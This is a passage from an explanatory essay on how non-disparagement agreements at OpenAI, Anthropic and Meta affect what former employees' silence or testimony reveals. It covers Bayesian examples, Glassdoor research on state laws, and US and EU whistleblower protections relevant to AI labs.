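Silence from departing employees is also evidence. In the original example, the chance of silence is 45% if the practice exists and 90% if it doesn't, so silence should lower the reader's estimate that the practice exists from 20% to 11%. Silence is weaker evidence when employees have strong reasons not to speak, which can include contracts as well as shares.

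#### When a second person says the same thing

A second account can add as much evidence as the first, but only if it is independent. Under the original assumptions, once one person has spoken, the chance that at least one more will is 34% if the practice exists and about 5% if it doesn't. The second account multiplies the odds that the practice exists by another 7, raising the probability from 59% to 91%.

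Now suppose that people also repeat what they hear. After the first account, there is a 30% chance that a former colleague who knows nothing about the practice will pass the story on as their own knowledge, whether or not it is true. The chance of a second account becomes 54% if the practice exists and 33% if it doesn't. Because these chances are much closer together, the second account multiplies the odds by only 1.6 and raises the probability that the practice exists to 70%. If the reader learns for certain that the second person was repeating the first, the probability should return to 59%.

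People who describe the same events are rarely either fully independent or fully reliant on a shared source. Four former OpenAI insiders testified about Altman's honesty, and each described some dealings with him firsthand. But the screenshots in Ilya Sutskever's memo to the board came mostly or entirely from Mira Murati. Murati's and Sutskever's accounts of what each heard Altman say therefore count as two pieces of evidence, while the screenshots count as one, however many people found them convincing.

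## What non-disparagement agreements do to the evidence

Non-disparagement agreements, in which former employees promise not to criticize a company, can keep the public from learning what those employees know. The agreements also make silence harder to interpret, because a former employee who says nothing may have no complaints or may have promised not to voice any.

### OpenAI's exit contract

Until May 2024, OpenAI used departing employees' equity to get them to promise not to disparage the company. Much of their pay came as units in a holding company, which work much like shares. When employees resigned, OpenAI (2024) wrote to them that, to keep any vested units, they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days".

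In a release of claims, the signer usually agrees not to sue. OpenAI's release covered claims about retaliation and whistleblowing as well as unpaid bonuses. It also banned the signer from making "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements to any third party in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The ban had no end date and no exception for true statements.

Signers also had to keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever" from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. The section on confidential information gave OpenAI's policies, staffing and practices as examples, so signers would have needed the chief operating officer's written consent to make almost any claim about company practices based on inside knowledge. They also promised to return company documents, which they might have needed to prove what they said.

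In return, they got nothing beyond the units they had already earned. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take the units back and recover damages and legal costs. Disputes went to private arbitration, so even these might have left no public record.

The release did allow signers to give information to government agencies, obey court orders and talk about sexual harassment. But they agreed not to take any money from a case an agency brought on their behalf.

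OpenAI also pressed people to sign quickly. Emails obtained by Vox show that a company representative told one departing employee to sign within seven days, although the letter allowed 60. When another employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead warned that he could not take part in future share sales. Because OpenAI is not publicly traded, former employees depend on the sales it organizes, and units he could never sell would have been worth little to him.

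### How the contract became public

Departing OpenAI employees who signed the company's non-disparagement agreement also promised not to mention it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024, refused to sign and said so. On May 17, the Vox journalist Piper (2024), who had seen the agreement, reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that it banned signers from criticizing the company for life and that departing employees' equity was under threat.

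After the article came out, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

The next day Sam Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about canceling equity. He apologized and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

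On May 22, Vox published documents with executives' signatures. Kwon had signed the letter telling people to sign the release or lose their units, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Altman's signature appeared three times on the holding company's founding documents, which gave OpenAI several ways to cancel vested equity or block its sale. The founding documents are dated April 10, 2023, as is OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023).

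The documents and Altman's apology confirm that OpenAI made vested equity conditional on a promise not to criticize it. How much Altman knew is unresolved. His signature shows he approved the terms, but chief executives often sign long legal documents without reading them closely. Kwon's explanation is harder to accept, because he was the company's top lawyer when he signed a short letter containing the threat in plain language.

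The claim that OpenAI never canceled anyone's equity may well be true, since no former employee has publicly shown otherwise. Piper reported that Kokotajlo confirmed that he had to "surrender" what would probably have been a huge sum, but Kokotajlo may have meant that he accepted the loss before OpenAI had acted on its threat. A threat can keep people from speaking even if it is never carried out.

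On May 23 OpenAI sent former employees a message promising not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former staff from the ban "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A mutual provision also stops the company from criticizing the former employee. Such terms are usually negotiated, and senior people are in the best position to get them, so some of those who knew most may have remained under the ban.

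The message also left unclear who could sell their units. When Vox asked, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". The spokesperson didn't say whether that included people who had refused to sign or who criticized the company.

### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements, in a milder form. In July 2024, after a post on the internet forum LessWrong raised the subject, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged there that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had begun removing them in June, after deciding that they conflicted with its mission.

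McCandlish also said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on this point. Neel Nanda, who had worked at Anthropic before joining Google DeepMind, replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence, and that Anthropic had since released him from it. McCandlish may not have known about that agreement. Their statements confirm that Anthropic used these agreements and that at least one was secret.

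Anthropic promised not to enforce the old agreements against people who raised concerns about safety. That left some doubt about whether people could freely criticize the company on other subjects, such as how it treats its staff.

### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

OpenAI and Anthropic backed down, but Meta has spent almost two years enforcing its agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams, who worked on global public policy at Facebook from 2011 until the company fired her in 2017. Her severance agreement banned her from disparaging the company. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir critical of Mark Zuckerberg and other executives.

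Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Meta immediately won an emergency ruling from an arbitrator after a hearing that Wynn-Williams did not attend. In her later lawsuit, she said Meta had sent the notice to an email address she hadn't used in years, according to PPC Land. The arbitrator barred her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, but her publisher could keep selling the book.

Meta called her allegations "false and defamatory", but the arbitrator did not decide whether they were. He found only that Meta was likely to prove she had broken her contract. PEN America pointed out that the order applies whether the allegations are true or false.

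Fortune (2026) reported that Meta wants $50,000 from Sarah Wynn-Williams for each violation. Meta paid her $780,000 when she left, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*, so 16 violations would cost her more than she received. In June 2026 she asked a federal court in California to stop the arbitration and lift the order, according to her lawyers' announcement, *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (Selendy Gay, 2026). She says she signed under duress. At a hearing in August, Meta answered that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she took the money.

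The order was still in force in early December, according to *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026). Wynn-Williams has written that she often starts to say something and stops. She has testified to a Senate subcommittee, but reporters cannot freely question her about the book. Readers therefore have her account without follow-up interviews that might reveal memory errors or add missing details.

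#### What other evidence shows about the memoir

Some of the memoir's main claims can be checked against earlier evidence. Wynn-Williams describes Zuckerberg's efforts to win favor with Chinese officials. In November 2016 the New York Times reported that Facebook had built software to keep posts out of users' feeds in particular places, as a possible way into China. Meta has since acknowledged its interest in China but points out that it never launched there. This evidence confirms that Facebook courted Beijing and was prepared to consider censorship, but the wider charge that it colluded with the government to silence critics is unresolved.

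She also alleges that Facebook helped advertisers reach teenage girls when they felt bad about themselves. In 2017 The Australian described a leaked document in which Facebook staff told an advertiser they could identify when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it did not let advertisers target people by emotional state. The document partly confirms her claim. It shows that Facebook promoted its ability to detect these moods, but not that anyone used it to place advertisements.

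Her allegations of sexual harassment are unresolved. Meta told KQED that an investigation at the time had found them "misleading and unfounded" and that it had fired her for poor performance and toxic behavior. Meta has not published that investigation, in which it was judging accusations against its own executives.

Meta described the book as a mix of "out-of-date and previously reported claims" and false accusations about executives. By calling only the accusations false, the company came close to conceding that some of the book was accurate, but the ban applies equally to both.

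### What happened when states narrowed these agreements

Individual cases show that agreements can silence people, but not how much criticism is missing overall. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) estimates the missing amount from employee reviews on Glassdoor. The paper uses "non-disclosure agreement" broadly, because companies often ban criticism in the same contract that requires confidentiality.

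California and New Jersey in 2019, and Illinois in 2020, stopped employers from using non-disparagement agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. These states also passed other laws against harassment around that time, which may have improved workplaces, so a simple before-and-after comparison of ratings would have been misleading. Sockin and colleagues therefore tested whether ratings changed more after the restrictions took effect in industries where the agreements were common than in other industries, and whether that difference was larger than in states without the restrictions.

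In a survey of 33,000 workers, which supplied the coverage figures for each industry, the share covered by the agreements ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional and technical services. The ratings came from about 3.7 million reviews written between 2015 and mid-2021. A law lowered ratings by an estimated 0.27 stars times the share of workers covered. In an industry with 60% coverage, that is a fall of 0.16 stars, or nearly 5%, from an average of about 3.5.

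The change came mostly from people writing more about problems. The drawbacks section of reviews grew by about 8%, while the advantages section did not grow. Mentions of harassment or bullying rose by 22%, though only from 1.9% of reviews to about 2.3%. In the published version of the study, which the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) summarizes, ratings fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%.

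The laws probably allowed only part of the criticism that agreements suppress. They covered unlawful conduct, and a claim that a company neglects safety may not allege anything illegal. Anonymity also already gave Glassdoor reviewers some protection. A person who criticizes a former employer by name has more to fear, so the effect on public accounts could be larger.

Contracts don't explain the whole change. The laws also protected workers against retaliation, and Sockin and colleagues attribute 20% to 30% of the effect to news coverage that drew attention to the subject. They measured how common the agreements were in each industry, so they could not tell whether a particular reviewer had signed one.

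#### Whether the extra criticism was accurate

The fall in ratings does not show whether the new criticism was true, because ratings would also have fallen if the laws had mainly encouraged resentful people to exaggerate. Sockin and colleagues found some evidence against that explanation. After the laws took effect, reviewers became about 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title, and the drop was larger for more negative reviews. People who invent a story have little reason to make themselves easier to identify. Complaints to the federal agencies for job discrimination and workplace safety also rose.

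Research on similar laws gives further indirect support. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that companies in the affected states received more press coverage, that articles became more negative and that share prices reacted more strongly to them. Investors apparently found the articles more informative, though investors can be wrong. An early draft of *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that workplace safety and other conditions improved after such laws. Companies may have fixed real problems once employees could discuss them, although the threat of exposure could also have improved conditions without anyone speaking up.

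### How to read silence

In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 employees, a single account multiplied the odds that a bad practice existed by 5.8, while silence roughly halved them.

If everyone signs a non-disparagement agreement that makes them a quarter as likely to speak, whether what they would say is true or false, an account still multiplies the odds that the practice exists by about 7. Silence has a probability of 82% if the practice exists and 98% if it doesn't, so it multiplies those odds by 0.84 and is very weak evidence against the practice.

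This result depends on the agreement reducing true and false statements equally. The table shows how unequal reductions would change the estimate of a reader who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the practice exists.

| Effect of the agreement | One account multiplies the odds by | 20% becomes | Silence multiplies the odds by | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 5.8 | 59% | 0.49 | 11% |
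| True and false speech both fall to a quarter | 7.4 | 65% | 0.84 | 17% |
| Only true speech falls to a quarter | 1.9 | 32% | 0.90 | 18% |
| Only false speech falls to a quarter | 22 | 85% | 0.46 | 10% |

Non-disparagement agreements probably deter true criticism more than false criticism. A former employee who spreads a damaging falsehood already risks a defamation suit. One who tells the truth can defend against such a suit by proving the statement true, but truth is no defense to breaking a promise not to disparage, so the agreement adds the most risk for people who tell the truth. At OpenAI, the threat was also greatest for people with a lot of vested equity, who had usually been there longer and knew more.

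Non-disparagement agreements may also screen out weak complaints. Someone with strong evidence of a serious danger may speak despite the consequences, as Kokotajlo was prepared to, while someone with a vague grievance may decide that complaining isn't worth a lawsuit. Nobody has measured whether the agreements deter weak complaints more than well-supported ones.

#### Who was free to speak

Readers can interpret silence only if they know who has signed a non-disparagement agreement. Before May 2024, a reader who did not know about OpenAI's exit contract would have been reassured to see that few former employees criticized the company. In the example, that mistake lowers the estimate to 11% instead of 17%.

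*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post written shortly after OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, listed more than 500 people who might have signed one and invited anyone not bound to say so. At the time, only five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them. The list probably included many people who had never signed, and several people asked for corrections.

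Replies to the post show why someone might stay quiet after being released from an agreement. One former employee received an email that lifted the ban on criticism but apparently not the duty to keep the agreement secret, and asked OpenAI for permission before mentioning it. Others received an email saying only that the company "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than a release because the company could later decide to enforce it.

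Another signer wrote that the financial threat had never affected their decisions and that they had assumed the ban did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. They gave more weight to confidentiality agreements and to informal pressures, such as the fear that a lab would stop collaborating or make life harder for their friends there. This is one person's recollection, but OpenAI's documents support the point about confidentiality. Even Kokotajlo, who refused the exit contract, had presumably signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined. Platformer suggested that such agreements might explain why he and the other signers of *A Right to Warn* offered so few specifics.

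A company that drops its non-disparagement agreements removes only one of several reasons for former employees to stay silent. They become freer to give their opinions, but they may still be unable to describe the practices those opinions are based on.

### The case for such agreements

Employers have legitimate reasons to want former employees to stay quiet. An unfair account can damage a company, which may be unable to answer it without disclosing personnel records or a customer's secrets. The Financial Times' *The NDA boom is bad for both employers and workers* (2021) acknowledges that no employer wants disgruntled former staff to criticize it unfairly, but replies that employers can already sue for defamation. That is a good answer to false statements of fact, but defamation suits are slow and expensive, and a company usually cannot sue over an opinion, however unfair.

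Employees can also benefit from these agreements. A company may offer more severance pay if it expects the payment to end the dispute, and a mutual agreement stops managers from damaging a former employee's reputation. Some people would rather have the money than the right to complain, and a ban on these agreements would leave them worse off.

That argument works better for Meta's agreement than for OpenAI's. Meta gave Wynn-Williams a large payment, though she says she was in no position to refuse it. OpenAI offered its employees only what they had already earned. Even a fair bargain affects outsiders, including job seekers, investors and the public. Sockin and colleagues argue that it also hurts good employers, who find it harder to stand out when their competitors' faults stay hidden.

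A company can protect its trade secrets without banning criticism by using a confidentiality agreement that defines those secrets narrowly. But Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues (2022) point out that the law gives American companies enormous latitude to decide what counts as confidential.

### What the law allowed by late 2026

Several laws limit non-disparagement agreements, but most protect only reports to an authority or disclosures about unlawful conduct. SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It does not protect a person who talks to a newspaper. The rule covers both private and public companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 to settle charges that its separation agreements made departing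 employees give up whistleblower awards. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements, which also restricted employees from receiving money from government cases.

The Speak Out Act, a 2022 federal law, makes non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements unenforceable in disputes over sexual assault or harassment, but only if the parties signed them before the dispute arose. It therefore leaves out most severance agreements and settlements that follow a complaint. It does not cover other subjects.

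California's SB 331 goes further. Since 2022 it has barred employers from using separation agreements to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and it requires a non-disparagement clause to include a sentence saying so. OpenAI's clause had no such sentence, although it made a general exception for rights that people cannot legally sign away. The law also gives departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer, which OpenAI's seven-day deadline would usually have allowed. SB 331 does not protect criticism of lawful conduct or apply to agreements signed before 2022, such as Wynn-Williams's.

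SB 53, California's AI safety law, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to use contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. The law protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it does not cover public statements.

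European Union law offers the broadest protection. Under the 2019 Whistleblower Directive, a contract can't waive the right to report a breach of EU law in the areas the directive covers, and people keep this right after leaving a job. They may also go public in some circumstances, for example if they reported a breach and the authorities took no appropriate action in time, or if the public faces imminent danger. The AI Act extended these protections to violations of its own rules from August 2026. However, the protections apply only to breaches of EU law, and someone who worked for an American company in California may not be able to rely on them.

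The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill part of the gap in the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, with supporters from both parties. It would protect current and former workers who report dangers from AI as well as violations of law, and no employment agreement could waive those rights. But it too mainly covers reports to the government, Congress or the employer. Congress had not passed it by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues were still urging lawmakers to act, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

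If Jan Leike had been subject to an enforceable ban on criticism when he complained in 2024 that his team was short of computing power, none of these American laws would clearly have protected him. He was not reporting to an agency, and giving a research team too few chips is not illegal.
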